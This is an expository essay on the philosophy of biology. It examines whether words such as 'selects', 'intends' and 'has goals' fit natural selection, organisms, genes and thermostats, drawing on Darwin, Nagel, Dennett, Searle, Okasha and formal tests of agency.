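# Whether words such as "intends", "controls" and "depends on" apply to evolution, emergent systems, and creators and their creations

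## What is in dispute when evolution is said to choose, want or control

Biologists and ordinary speakers often describe evolution with verbs normally used for people, as in "nature selects" or "a gene tries to spread". Such sentences are agentive descriptions, meaning that they present something as a doer with aims. People have argued about how to interpret them since Charles Darwin's day, and one of the earliest disputes was over the name of his theory, natural selection.

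Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory of natural selection independently, disliked its name. He complained to Darwin in a letter of 2 July 1866 that intelligent people kept failing to see natural selection as "self acting", and gave two recent examples. An anonymous reviewer in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had more or less accused Darwin of blindness for not seeing that selection needs an intelligent chooser to watch over it, as a breeder watches over his animals. The French philosopher Paul Janet, as Wallace understood him, held that thought and direction were essential to the process. Wallace blamed the vocabulary, because Darwin often compared nature with a breeder and wrote of Nature as someone who selects.

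Wallace proposed replacing "natural selection" with "survival of the fittest", a phrase that the philosopher Herbert Spencer had introduced in 1864. He thought nobody could suppose that the survival of the fittest required a chooser. He also thought "selection" was slightly wrong even as a metaphor, because nature exterminates the worst variations more than it picks out the best.

In his reply of 5 July, Darwin granted the advantages of Spencer's phrase but declined to replace "natural selection" with it. His main objection was that the phrase "cannot be used as a substantive governing a verb". A writer can say that natural selection preserves a variation, but "survival of the fittest preserves a variation" is awkward at best. Darwin noticed that Spencer himself still used "natural selection". The term was by then in wide use at home and abroad, and Darwin joked that whether it lasted would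 depend on the survival of the fittest.

Darwin wanted a noun that could govern verbs like "preserve" and "reject", but such a noun reads as the name of a doer, which is what Wallace wanted to avoid. Yet Wallace admitted that he was apt to personify nature himself, and when he rewrote one of Darwin's sentences as an example, he still called Nature "she" and described her as tending living beings.

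### What Darwin changed

Asa Gray, the Harvard botanist, made this complaint in 1857, before the *Origin of Species* was published, when he objected to the use of natural selection as an agent. Darwin replied on 29 November 1857 that he used the term as a geologist uses "denudation", for the combined result of several actions, and that he needed some abbreviation. Without one he would have to keep writing out a formula about the tendency of slight useful variations to survive the struggle for life and to be inherited. Others raised the matter once the book was out. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, Henry Holland found that one could read the term as a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an act of will. In June 1860 Darwin conceded to the geologist Charles Lyell that it was probably a bad term, but he thought that changing it would only deepen the confusion.

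Darwin kept the term "natural selection" but qualified it. The first edition of the *Origin* described natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation in the world, and in the second, of 1860, he inserted the word "metaphorically". In the third, of 1861, he asked permission to personify Nature before writing that it cares nothing for appearances. He also added a paragraph defending the term. He conceded there that "natural selection", taken literally, was a misnomer, which he changed to "false term" in 1869. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, though no acid elects the base it combines with, and that writers described gravity as "ruling" the planets without anyone protesting. He said that by Nature he meant only the combined action and product of many natural laws, and by laws only the observed sequence of events. He expected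 the objections to go away once people became a little more familiar with the term.

This defence came five years before Wallace's letter. The letter seems to have led Darwin to make scattered insertions in the fifth edition, of 1869. He added Spencer's phrase to the heading of the fourth chapter, at seven places in its text and at six places elsewhere. He also added a sentence calling the phrase "more accurate" and sometimes equally convenient. He did not change the sentence that Wallace had singled out, in which man selects for his own good and Nature only for the good of the being she tends.

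Darwin's comparison with gravity only partly supports his case. Few readers who learn that gravity rules the planets look for a ruler, but eyes and wings look designed, and natural theologians such as William Paley had argued from that appearance to a designer. Readers are therefore half inclined to take a verb of choosing literally when it is applied to eyes and wings. The *Quarterly Journal* reviewer still took such a verb literally five years after Darwin had printed his explanation.

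The phrase Wallace proposed, "survival of the fittest", also caused problems. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, readers have often taken "fittest" to mean strongest or healthiest, and Spencer had to defend the phrase against James Martineau, who read it as survival of the better. Changing the term was not enough, so one has to spell out what a sentence claims.

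### Natural selection as an emergent process

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable differences affect survival and reproduction. Darwin gave Gray an example from the Cumberland mountains, where people had turned out several varieties of sheep together. One breed did so much better than the others that it starved them to death. Darwin said that natural selection "picks out this breed".

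The picking in natural selection is a difference in how many surviving offspring each kind leaves. In an invented example, a hillside starts with equal numbers of hardy and delicate sheep. Each kind breeds true, and a hardy sheep leaves, on average, six surviving lambs for every five that a delicate sheep leaves. The hardy make up about 55 per cent of the flock after one generation, about 86 per cent after ten, and more than 97 per cent after twenty. This happens without a shepherd sorting the sheep or any sheep trying to change the flock.

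Such a process is emergent because the parts produce a pattern of the whole by interacting, and no part contains a plan of it. Philosophers use "emergent" in a weak and a strong sense. A pattern is weakly emergent if someone who knew everything about the parts and their interactions could in principle derive it, even if only by working through the interactions step by step. It is strongly emergent if even that knowledge would not be enough, so that the whole has properties or powers beyond anything that follows from its parts. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is strongly emergent, and consciousness is the usual candidate. The change in the flock is weakly emergent, since it can be derived with a little multiplication.

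Whether something is emergent does not settle whether it has aims, though people on both sides of the dispute appeal to emergence. A traffic jam emerges from drivers braking and moves backwards along the road, but it has no aims. Human deliberation may also be emergent, a pattern that nerve cells produce together, with no single cell containing the plan, and people do have aims.

### Intention, intentionality and "as if"

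An intention is an agent's aim to bring something about, and it guides what the agent does. Intentionality is a wider notion. Philosophers use the term for being *about* something, as beliefs, desires, fears and memories are. Every intention has intentionality, because it is about the outcome it aims at, but many states with intentionality are not intentions. The belief that it rained last week, for example, is about the rain but is not an aim to do anything. When a philosopher offers an "intentional explanation" of what a bird does, they appeal to the bird's beliefs and desires generally, not just to its having acted on purpose.

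Evolution would literally intend an outcome only if something in the process represented that outcome and guided events towards it. Nothing in the example of the flock does this. Hardy sheep become more common because they have already left more lambs, and a future flock of hardy sheep plays no part in the explanation.

An as-if description speaks of aims or beliefs but asserts only that a system behaves as though it had them. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat the eggs that fellow workers lay. An evolutionary biologist may say that they do this because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. In Okasha's view, this is false as an account of what happens inside the bee, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid, and it is responding to hormonal impulses. The sentence can still be acceptable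 as an evolutionary explanation, provided that everyone understands the "goal" to be the function for which the habit evolved and not what triggers it in the bee.

Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between literal and as-if uses of such words. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right about the line, but adds that a blurred line still leaves clear cases on either side.

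### The process and its products

Much confusion comes from failing to separate claims about evolution, a change in populations over many generations, from claims about what it has produced, such as a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. Okasha argues that Darwinism obliges us to give up the idea that evolution is goal-directed, but that this is compatible with goal-directed behaviour in the organisms it produces. Goal-directedness here means, roughly, reaching the same end from different starting points and returning to course after a disturbance. A process need not share the properties of its products, and natural selection, for example, produced eyes although it cannot see.

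Conversely, even if salmon pursue ends, that is no evidence that the history that produced them was pursuing one. Yet the idea that evolution pursues an end persisted for a long time. Max Dresow and Alan Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, describe how theories of directed evolution became more popular in the decades after Darwin's death, while confidence in natural selection declined. Henri Bergson credited evolution with a vital impulse, the *élan vital*, and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin later built his own theory of directed evolution.

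These theories were forms of teleology, a word that means both explanation by goals or purposes and the phenomena that seem to need such explanation. By the 1950s the word had a bad reputation because it recalled Plato's divine craftsman, who imposes order on the world from outside, and the embryologist Hans Driesch's "entelechy", a principle supposed to explain how embryos develop towards an end. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this association had held back the study of adaptation for a century. In 1958 he therefore proposed that biologists call end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that they could recognise goal-directedness without suggesting that goals bring about their own fulfilment. A biologist could then say that a fish's swim bladder serves to keep it buoyant, while denying that the need for buoyancy produced the bladder. Evolution itself was not teleonomic in this sense,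 because Pittendrigh tied the word to the organisation of living things, and a population has no organisation of that kind.

Dresow and Love think that the word "teleonomy" added little. Its users never agreed on what it covered. For Ernst Mayr it came to mean processes and behaviours guided by a genetic program; for George Williams it was the name of a field of study; for Jacques Monod it was the "project" common to all living beings. From the 1970s, philosophers removed much of the reason for having the word by showing that an ordinary explanation by natural selection is already teleological in form. Hearts exist because they pump blood, in the sense that earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners left more offspring. The explanation refers to what past hearts did, so no cause comes after its effect. If such explanations are respectable, biologists do not need a special word to signal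 their unease about them. Dresow and Love allow that "teleonomy" might help to distinguish the phenomenon from the style of explanation, but they find that context nearly always does this anyway.

One can deny that anybody chose an organ and still explain the organ by its use. Darwin's own case rather supports this. In 1874 Asa Gray, who had objected to treating selection as an agent, praised him for bringing natural science back to teleology, and Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. The adjective "teleonomic" is perhaps worth keeping for explanations of an organ by its use, which use "in order to" as shorthand and assume an underlying mechanism.

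### Three verdicts

An agentive sentence may be literally true, a useful shorthand or misleading. Okasha frames nearly the same choice as one between objective fact, valuable heuristic and anthropomorphic bias, anthropomorphism being the habit of giving human traits to things without sufficient grounds. ("Heuristic" promises a little more than "shorthand": that the way of speaking helps people to find things out, besides saving words.)

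"The breeder selects the faster horses" is literally true. "Natural selection picked out the hardy sheep" is acceptable shorthand because it can be expanded into an explanation in which nobody picks anything. "Natural selection makes sheep vary" is misleading because selection only preserves useful variations that happen to arise. Darwin complained that some readers believed something similar.

Whether such a phrase is acceptable can also depend on the reader. Wallace told Darwin that his phrases were clear as daylight to the few but a stumbling block to the many. Shorthand will mislead readers who can't expand it, even if the writer can.

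The questions that decide between these verdicts build on one another. One needs a test for whether a thing has goals before asking whether those goals belong to the organism, the group or the gene, which Richard Dawkins called selfish. Both answers bear on whether selection intends anything, as talk of Mother Nature as a designer suggests. Control and dependency need separate tests, because having goals does not establish either. Gravity is said to "rule" the planets, but it does not use feedback to steer them towards a target state, and a lamb depends on grass that has no goals concerning the lamb. Claims about creators draw on all of these tests, since a maker may intend a thing to exist without intending everything it does, and calling the maker a parent or a master adds claims about care and authority. One's own readiness to see agents comes last, because it is easier to notice once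 one knows which descriptions fail.

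## Testing whether a system has goals

Philosophers and biologists have proposed several tests for whether a thing has goals, and they disagree even about a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count such devices as agents. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas held that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent but is not one.

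A bacterium, a heart and a gene are also useful cases for each test. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the food concentration around it is rising, so it drifts towards the food.

### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, developed a test based only on behaviour, building on work that Gerd Sommerhoff published in 1950. The two marks of goal-directedness are persistence (returning to course) and plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points). To apply the test, one names the supposed goal, starts the system in several states and interferes with it along the way.

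A thermostat passes the test, at least if the boiler counts as part of it. It brings a room to 20 degrees whether the room starts at 12 or 16, and does so again after someone opens a window. The bacterium passes too. A heart does less well. It returns to its resting rate after a sprint, but largely because nerves and hormones adjust it, so the marks belong more to the regulation of the whole circulation than to the heart. A gene, taken as a stretch of DNA, does nothing like correcting a course.

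But a marble in a bowl also passes the test, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim and returns there after a push. Nagel answered that the disturbance and the correction must be independent of each other. The marble's distance from the bottom determines the force on it, whereas a room can cool without the boiler firing if a wire breaks. In 1959, Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty with the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat's behaviour cannot converge on a mouse that isn't there, yet most people would say the cat is after a mouse. A defender of the test has to appeal to what the cat would do if a mouse came out.

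Philosophers never agreed on necessary and sufficient conditions that would sort out all such cases. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, therefore postpone the search for them. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, made up of at least two partly independent components, so that a thing can have much of one and little of the other. On this approach it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no for the thermostat. It has some persistence, within the power of the boiler, and a little plasticity. (Field theory, which *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) summarises, adds that the source of goal-directed behaviour is a spatial field outside the thing, as the food gradient is outside the bacterium.)

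In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama set a stricter standard for behaviour. The system must begin an action in relation to a goal and, while carrying it out, compensate for disturbances or change its strategy. It must also finish appropriately, by registering success and moving on, by persisting in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or by giving up coherently. The thermostat seems unable to give up. If a window stays open all January, it keeps the heating on until the fuel runs out.

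### The relocation test

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a goal belongs to a thing or to something larger that contains it, as the heart shows. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a thought experiment to decide this. They imagine moving the entity elsewhere in its biologically normal environment and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce there. The normal environment consists of the components, conditions and interactions with which the entity routinely exchanges material, energy or information. If the entity needs only the resources this environment offers, it is a candidate for having goals. If it would survive only when put back in a particular position in a larger whole, it is a part, and any goals are better ascribed to the whole.

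They say "candidate" because they prefer to bypass the dispute over whether a bacterium really represents its surroundings, or a goal, and passing their test does not settle it. They also consider only survival and reproduction as goals, because otherwise the answer depends on the time span one has in mind. One could equally well say that a cheetah's goal is to catch its prey or to have offspring.

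A human gene fails the test. If someone moved it to a random spot in the cell's nucleus, the cell would generally not copy it, because copying starts only at sites called origins of replication, which a gene on its own lacks. It would do worse in the cytoplasm outside the nucleus, where nothing would repair damage to it and the cell might recognise it as foreign DNA and break it down. A chromosome does slightly better because it contains origins of replication, so the cell could copy it anywhere in the nucleus, though not outside.

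Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that spread within a genome through an RNA copy, which an enzyme turns back into DNA that enters the genome at a new place. An autonomous retrotransposon encodes the enzymes it needs for this. It can persist and multiply in the environment of a cell, so it counts as a candidate for having goals. A non-autonomous one has to use the enzymes of its autonomous relatives, so it passes the test only in a cell where those enzymes are present. It is hard here to distinguish using resources from being part of something, since even an autonomous retrotransposon relies on the cell to make its RNA copy.

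Bacteria and other free-living cells pass the test easily. Many animal cells pass to a lesser extent, since they can survive for a time if moved within the body and biologists can grow them on a gel in a dish, but long motor neurons cannot live like that. A heart fails the test because a surgeon has to connect a transplanted heart to the body's other systems before it can carry on. Most tissues fail for similar reasons. A skin graft, for example, dies without a blood supply. Organoids, the miniature organ-like structures that biologists grow from stem cells, live only under very particular conditions and would die if someone put them down at random in the laboratory, so they fail too, although they may look like counterexamples.

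A honeybee colony passes the test because it goes on developing and reproducing after beekeepers move its whole hive. In the wild, many social bees and ants relocate and split their colonies without help.

Bourrat and Barron restrict the test to living systems, so they don't say whether the thermostat passes. It would fail if the test were applied to it, because it neither repairs nor copies itself. It passed the test of persistence and plasticity because that test is about steering towards a target, which a thing can do without maintaining itself.

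Bourrat and Barron concede that somebody has to choose the environment for the test, and that the choice is partly arbitrary. They compare this with the reference-class problem in probability. A person's chance of dying this year depends on whether one counts them among smokers, people over sixty or cyclists, and nobody has a general rule for choosing. The choice of environment can change the result completely for a single worker honeybee. She flies home and carries on if she is put down in a meadow within reach of her hive, but soon dies in a meadow without one. Yet the test was meant to decide whether the hive is part of her environment or the whole to which she belongs. The choice matters less for genes and hearts, because they fail in any environment that a biologist would consider normal for them.

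### When goal-talk is useful anyway

Explaining a system by a purpose can still be valid if the system fails the test. Bourrat and Barron separate whether a system is a candidate for goals from whether an explanation of it mentions goals. An algorithmic explanation describes the mechanism step by step, while a teleonomic one assumes the mechanism and uses phrases such as "in order to" or "for". The two distinctions can be combined in a table.

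| | Algorithmic explanation | Teleonomic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate for goals** | An account of the mechanism by which a bacterium regulates its genes or a plant responds to drought | "A cheetah hunts in order to obtain food" |
| **Not a candidate** | An account of a standard biochemical pathway | "A gene has the goal of making copies of itself"; "the heart is for pumping blood" |

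A full algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book, with sections on how fluids flow through elastic vessels, how muscle contracts and how nerves work. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a shorthand that omits these details, which are often unnecessary. Biologists can also use such shorthand to guide research, because if they suppose that a structure has a purpose, they can work out what else should be true of it and check.

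Such shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once explained worker bees by saying that their role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which hid how much the workers collectively control the queen. People can also forget that the purpose was shorthand. According to Bourrat and Barron, much of the confusion about purpose in biology comes from moving between the cells of the table without noticing. Someone may begin by saying "a gene has the goal of making copies" as shorthand, since a gene is not a candidate for having goals, and end up speaking of the gene as they would of the cheetah.

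### Dennett's three stances

Bourrat and Barron separate the question of whether it is useful to describe a thing as having goals from the question of whether it could have them. Daniel Dennett connected the two questions much more closely. His intentional stance is one of three strategies for predicting what a system will do, and his early example of a chess computer shows how they differ.

- From the **physical stance**, one predicts the next move from the states of the circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but it is hopelessly laborious.
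- From the **design stance**, one predicts it from the program, on the assumption that the machine works as its makers designed it to.
- From the **intentional stance**, one assumes that the machine wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then works out what the best move would be.

Someone who knows nothing about the circuits or the program can still use the intentional stance, and against a good chess computer it may be the only stance that works in practice. For Dennett, this gain in prediction justifies talk of beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, a lecture published in 1981, he asked why we should not say that the lectern in front of him believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. That belief and desire would correctly predict that the lectern stays still, but everyone could already predict this, so attributing them to the lectern does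 not improve the prediction.

Describing a thermostat as having goals is only slightly more useful than describing the lectern that way. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts what it will do, but so does "it is built to switch at 20 degrees". Dennett was willing to call the thermostat a limiting case of a system with beliefs. He pointed out that nothing ties its few "beliefs" to temperature in particular, since the same switching mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank. If an engineer gave it more senses and more ways of acting, it would fit fewer and fewer situations, and descriptions of its beliefs would become more specific and more useful. Dennett thought there was no particular point in this process where real belief would begin.

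Assuming that the bacterium is after the food helps predict its behaviour, though the rule about tumbling predicts it in more detail. The design stance is enough to predict what a heart does. Attributing goals to genes improves prediction more than one might expect. Richard Dawkins showed that evolutionary biologists can explain and predict a good deal by treating a variant of a gene as if it were trying to maximise its copies. If predictive gain is the standard, talk of a gene's aims has some justification, even though a gene fails the relocation test completely.

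The intentional stance reveals patterns that exist whether or not anyone needs them, and in this respect Dennett's view is less deflationary than it sounds. The gain from the stance might seem to depend on the predictor's ignorance, since a being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need it. Dennett imagined Martians with this ability watching a stockbroker order shares. They could predict the movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his voice, but they would miss the fact that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with different movements and the same effect on the market. One sees that pattern only from the intentional stance.

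### Formal versions of the test

Several researchers have tried to state mathematically what it takes to treat a system as an agent. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer who already knows how a system works physically can interpret its internal states as beliefs without contradiction. Dennett's test is instead whether treating the system as an agent helps predict what it does.

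The system is a machine with internal states. At each step it receives an input and moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and each state *m* fixes an output *ω(m)*. The observer supplies an imaginary problem, of a kind known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of hidden states that the world might be in, a model of how these change and what inputs they produce, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. The observer also supplies a map *ψ*, which assigns to each internal state *m* a belief *ψ(m)*, that is, a probability for each hidden state. The interpretation is consistent if two conditions hold:

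1. When an input moves the machine from *m* to *m′*, the new belief *ψ(m′)* is the one that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, yields from the old belief, the action and the input.
2. The output is always the best action given the belief. In symbols, *ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))*, where *π\** is the policy that maximises the expected total of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

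A minimal example is a hypothetical thermostat with two internal states, ON and OFF. A reading of "cold" puts it into ON, where it heats, and a reading of "warm" puts it into OFF, where it idles. The hidden state is whether the room is actually cold or warm, and the model assumes that the readings are always right. ON stands for certainty that the room is cold, and OFF for certainty that it is warm. After a reading of "cold", Bayes' rule gives certainty that the room is cold, which is what ON stands for, so the first condition holds. If the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or idling in a warm one, and 0 otherwise, the thermostat earns the largest possible reward at every step, so the second condition also holds. It is therefore consistent to say that the thermostat believes its readings and wants a comfortable room.

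An absurd interpretation of the thermostat is equally consistent. In its model, the readings are always wrong, ON maps to certainty that the room is *warm*, and the reward is for heating warm rooms and leaving cold ones alone. Both conditions still hold. The thermostat's attributed beliefs and desires are now both reversed, but it behaves identically because changes in the two can cancel each other out. The formal test permits this interpretation because Biehl and Virgo require only that beliefs and goals be consistent with each other. The hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need not match anything in the actual environment.

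In Biehl and Virgo's own example, beliefs come in degrees. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. When the number is 0.5, the machine takes an action that, according to the model, gives the hidden state a probability of 0.45 of being 1 at the next step. The input "2" has a probability of 0.1 if the hidden state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. After that input, Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.33), or 0.12, that the hidden state is 1. The machine's physical rule changes its internal state to exactly the same number. Biehl and Virgo take the result that the machine's actions are also optimal from a solution Edward Sondik published in 1978.

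McGregor and colleagues attribute goals to a system using only its input-output behaviour, not its internal workings. They describe the system by a *transducer*, which specifies how likely each output is given the inputs and outputs so far. They couple it to a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and sends back sensory inputs, and in which an event called success may occur at each step. If no other behaviour would make success more likely to occur at least once, then one may attribute to the system the beliefs and the goal that the teleo-environment represents. The beliefs and the goal are hard to separate within a teleo-environment.

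The beliefs one attributes this way can change oddly over time. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. It succeeds on the first step with a probability of 0.9 and moves to environment X; otherwise it moves to environment Y. It cannot tell which one it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. An ordinary Bayesian would consider X nine times as likely and choose A. But the agent has already succeeded if it is in X, so a second success there adds nothing. Always choosing A leaves the probability of at least one success at 0.9, whereas choosing B raises it to 1. The best agent therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y. In general, the attributed beliefs update by Bayes' rule if one also conditions on the agent not having succeeded yet, whether or not that is true.

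A system's behaviour hardly narrows down what its goal could be. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best one for some teleo-environment, and that no behaviour involving chance is. So a goal together with beliefs can single out one behaviour, but usually many teleo-environments fit the same behaviour, and they can be of quite different kinds. A trivial one is always available, in which the system "believes" that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. By this standard a rock would be a perfectly rational agent, with the same sort of goal as the lectern.

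Finding a goal for which a system's behaviour is optimal doesn't show that the system is an agent, because such a goal always exists if the behaviour is deterministic. We therefore have to identify agents mostly by how much attributing goals to them improves our predictions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and computing power may supply it, because an attribution as complicated as the behaviour it explains saves no effort.

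### Searle's objection

John Searle thought that Dennett's whole approach rested on a confusion. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compared a person who says "I am thirsty" with one who says "my lawn is thirsty". The first reports a real state with intentionality, a desire to drink. The second is speaking figuratively about a lawn that needs water, and has not discovered a different and simpler kind of thirst. As-if intentionality, in Searle's view, is not a kind of intentionality at all, just as a fake banknote is not a kind of money. (He set apart the meaning of words and maps, which is real but borrowed from the people who use them.)

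He argued that giving up the distinction leads to absurdity. We can describe water flowing downhill as trying to reach the bottom and cleverly finding the line of least resistance. If behaving as though it had aims were enough for something to have them, water would have aims, and so would everything else that follows a regular course. McGregor and colleagues make the same point with their proof about trivial attributions.

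Dennett's reply to the water example is the same as his reply about the lectern. Calling the water clever does not help us predict anything that we could not already predict from gravity and the shape of the hill, so his test does not justify it. More fundamentally, he denied that people have the further thing that Searle said the lawn lacks. For Dennett, a system has beliefs in the fullest sense there is if one can predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance. He thought that human beings, too, get whatever intentionality they have from the process that shaped them, and that none of it is original or underived.

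The reply handles the example of water better than that of the thirsty lawn, because thirst is partly a feeling, and successful predictions don't show that a lawn feels anything. But many of the disputed words do not obviously require feeling. Saying that a bacterium is heading for the food may mean only that it would correct its course, which can be checked without deciding between Searle and Dennett. The dispute matters more for words such as "wants", "believes" and "intends". Searle rejected these altogether for thermostats and genes, and even Dennett allowed the thermostat only as a limiting case, so a sentence that applies them to such things should not be read as reporting a state like a person's.

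### Are organisms really agents?

Some biologists and philosophers think that "as if" is too weak for living things. According to a Quanta Magazine article (2026), hardly anyone disputes that a bird building a nest or a white blood cell chasing a bacterium is goal-directed, but people disagree about what that means. In 2022, Sonia Sultan and colleagues defined agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. A survey for the John Templeton Foundation calls this definition typical.

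The philosopher Denis Walsh argues from the relation between means and goals. If an organism would have reached the same end by different means had the circumstances been different, then the end helps to explain the means. This resembles plasticity, but Walsh draws the stronger conclusion that some events need two explanations, one by the mechanisms that cause them and one by the purposes they serve. He holds that the second remains valid even when the first is complete. Bourrat and Barron doubt he has shown that purposes cannot in principle be reduced to mechanisms. They accept only a weak teleology, in which explanations by goals are useful but a full mechanistic account remains possible.

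Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency. They contrast a trout swimming against the current with the water, which just runs downhill. Their "agency" includes the basic work of staying alive. For example, a cell adds more unsaturated fats to its membrane when the membrane starts to stiffen, and more saturated fats when it becomes too fluid. They also describe higher levels of agency, up to the capacity to follow goals conceived in advance, which is most developed in humans. On this view a bacterium is an agent, but a gene is not, because the cell copies, repairs and uses it. A heart is not an agent either, because agency requires at least an intact cell and belongs to the organism as a whole. The definition applies only to organisms, so it excludes thermostats from the start and is more a decision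 about how to use the word than a test.

The organisational account gives a reason for drawing the line there. An organism's parts produce and maintain one another, and so maintain the whole that each part depends on. Supporters of the account trace this idea to Immanuel Kant. The organism's activity therefore has a natural goal, which is to keep that organisation going. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that all organisms can pursue their own goals in this sense without intentions, cognition or consciousness. A thermostat does not maintain its own parts. Soto and colleagues conclude that any agency a machine appears to have comes from outside it and reflects the agency of its makers.

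Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, thinks that the account succeeds, but with a trade-off. Its simplest form explains purposes without any mysterious causes, but the only purpose it covers is the upkeep of a stable organisation. That fits an adult body but not obviously an embryo, whose organisation keeps changing. Widening the account to include organisms that regulate how they change covers development better, but makes it hard to say what the goal is in purely natural terms. She traces the difficulty to a problem about identity, which she takes from the Kant scholar Thomas Teufel's criticism of related views. A whole can maintain itself by acting on its own parts only if it is the same whole before and after. But if a whole is nothing more than its parts, replacing some of them produces a different whole, and one arrangement of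 matter has merely caused the next.

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, does not limit goals to living things. In a 2020 essay, he and Dennett argued that engineers have had a practical science of machines with goals since the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, and that biologists should catch up. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* describes a continuum on which evolution leads from simple homeostasis (keeping some quantity steady) through memory and anticipation to large-scale goals. A thermostat would presumably sit near the bottom. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) want to judge claims about goals by experiment and by whether they lead to the discovery of new capabilities, whatever a system is made of and however it came about. This test is close to Dennett's predictive gain. Bourrat and Barron complain that Levin often leaves it unclear whether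 he means "has goals" or "is worth treating as if it had goals".

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject the movement. They argue that the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. In one of their arguments, as Cuciniello reports it, particular parts, such as certain neurons or genes, control the process when an animal escapes a predator or a yeast cell goes through its cycle. To say that "the whole system" controls the process is, in their words, "not a well-formed causal statement". They allow that the organisational account may be a defensible form of holism, though they play down its talk of purposes.

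DiFrisco and Gawne's argument is strong against the view that agency is an extra cause alongside an organism's mechanisms. It is weaker against the more modest view that agency consists in how those mechanisms work together. Freezing is a real change in water even though it comes from interactions among molecules, and nobody proposes a separate freezing force. Similarly, a biologist can say that a bacterium really is goal-directed and mean that its receptors, its motor and the chemistry between them keep bringing it back towards food. They could accept that description, but they would ask what calling it "agency" adds. If the word is only a convenient summary, its value depends on the predictions and experiments it suggests.

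## Deciding whose goals they are: gene, organism or group

When a biologist says that a trait serves a goal, the goal might belong to a gene, a cell, an organism, or a group such as a herd or colony. The choice affects what the biologist predicts, because a change that helps a gene spread can harm the animal carrying it, and a change that helps the animal can harm its group.

### Unity of purpose

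Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) is about this problem. It examines "agential thinking", the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's name for describing evolution in terms of agents with goals and strategies. Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021) defines it as modelling a thing or process as making a choice to achieve a goal. For example, a biologist thinks this way when she describes a cactus's spines as a strategy for surviving among hungry animals, although a cactus cannot reason about means and ends.

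Okasha distinguishes two uses of agential thinking. Type 1 treats something that has evolved, such as a cactus, a gene or an ant colony, as an agent. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent, as when people speak of Mother Nature choosing. He wants biologists to give up type 2, but he defends type 1 wherever the evolved thing has "unity of purpose". An organism has this if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness (roughly, its success in passing on its genes). Philosophers had already proposed a similar condition for human agency. A person must settle conflicts among her motives before she can do one thing rather than another, and they must stay settled long enough for her to carry out a plan.

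Unity of purpose fails in some flowering plants. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a few genes of their own, which most plants pass on through seeds but not through pollen. In some species, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. Okasha says that male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant, because the plant loses half of its ways of reproducing. But biologists can describe it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, because it makes them more common in later generations.

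He grants that genes are otherwise poor candidates. He accepts three grounds for calling something agent-like: goal-directed behaviour, flexible responses to circumstances, and adaptations. Genes have only the last of these, which is consistent with their failing the relocation test.

Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, doubts that unity of purpose can tell us when to attribute goals to a gene instead of the organism. If the condition is applied strictly, it excludes nearly every organism, because nearly every genome contains something that spreads at the expense of the rest. Okasha does not intend it so strictly. But if an organism can have some disunity and still be an agent, a single gene that spreads in this way does not force us to attribute the goals to the gene. We could equally say that the plant is still an agent despite the conflict with its mitochondria, just as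 a person with mixed motives can still act for reasons.

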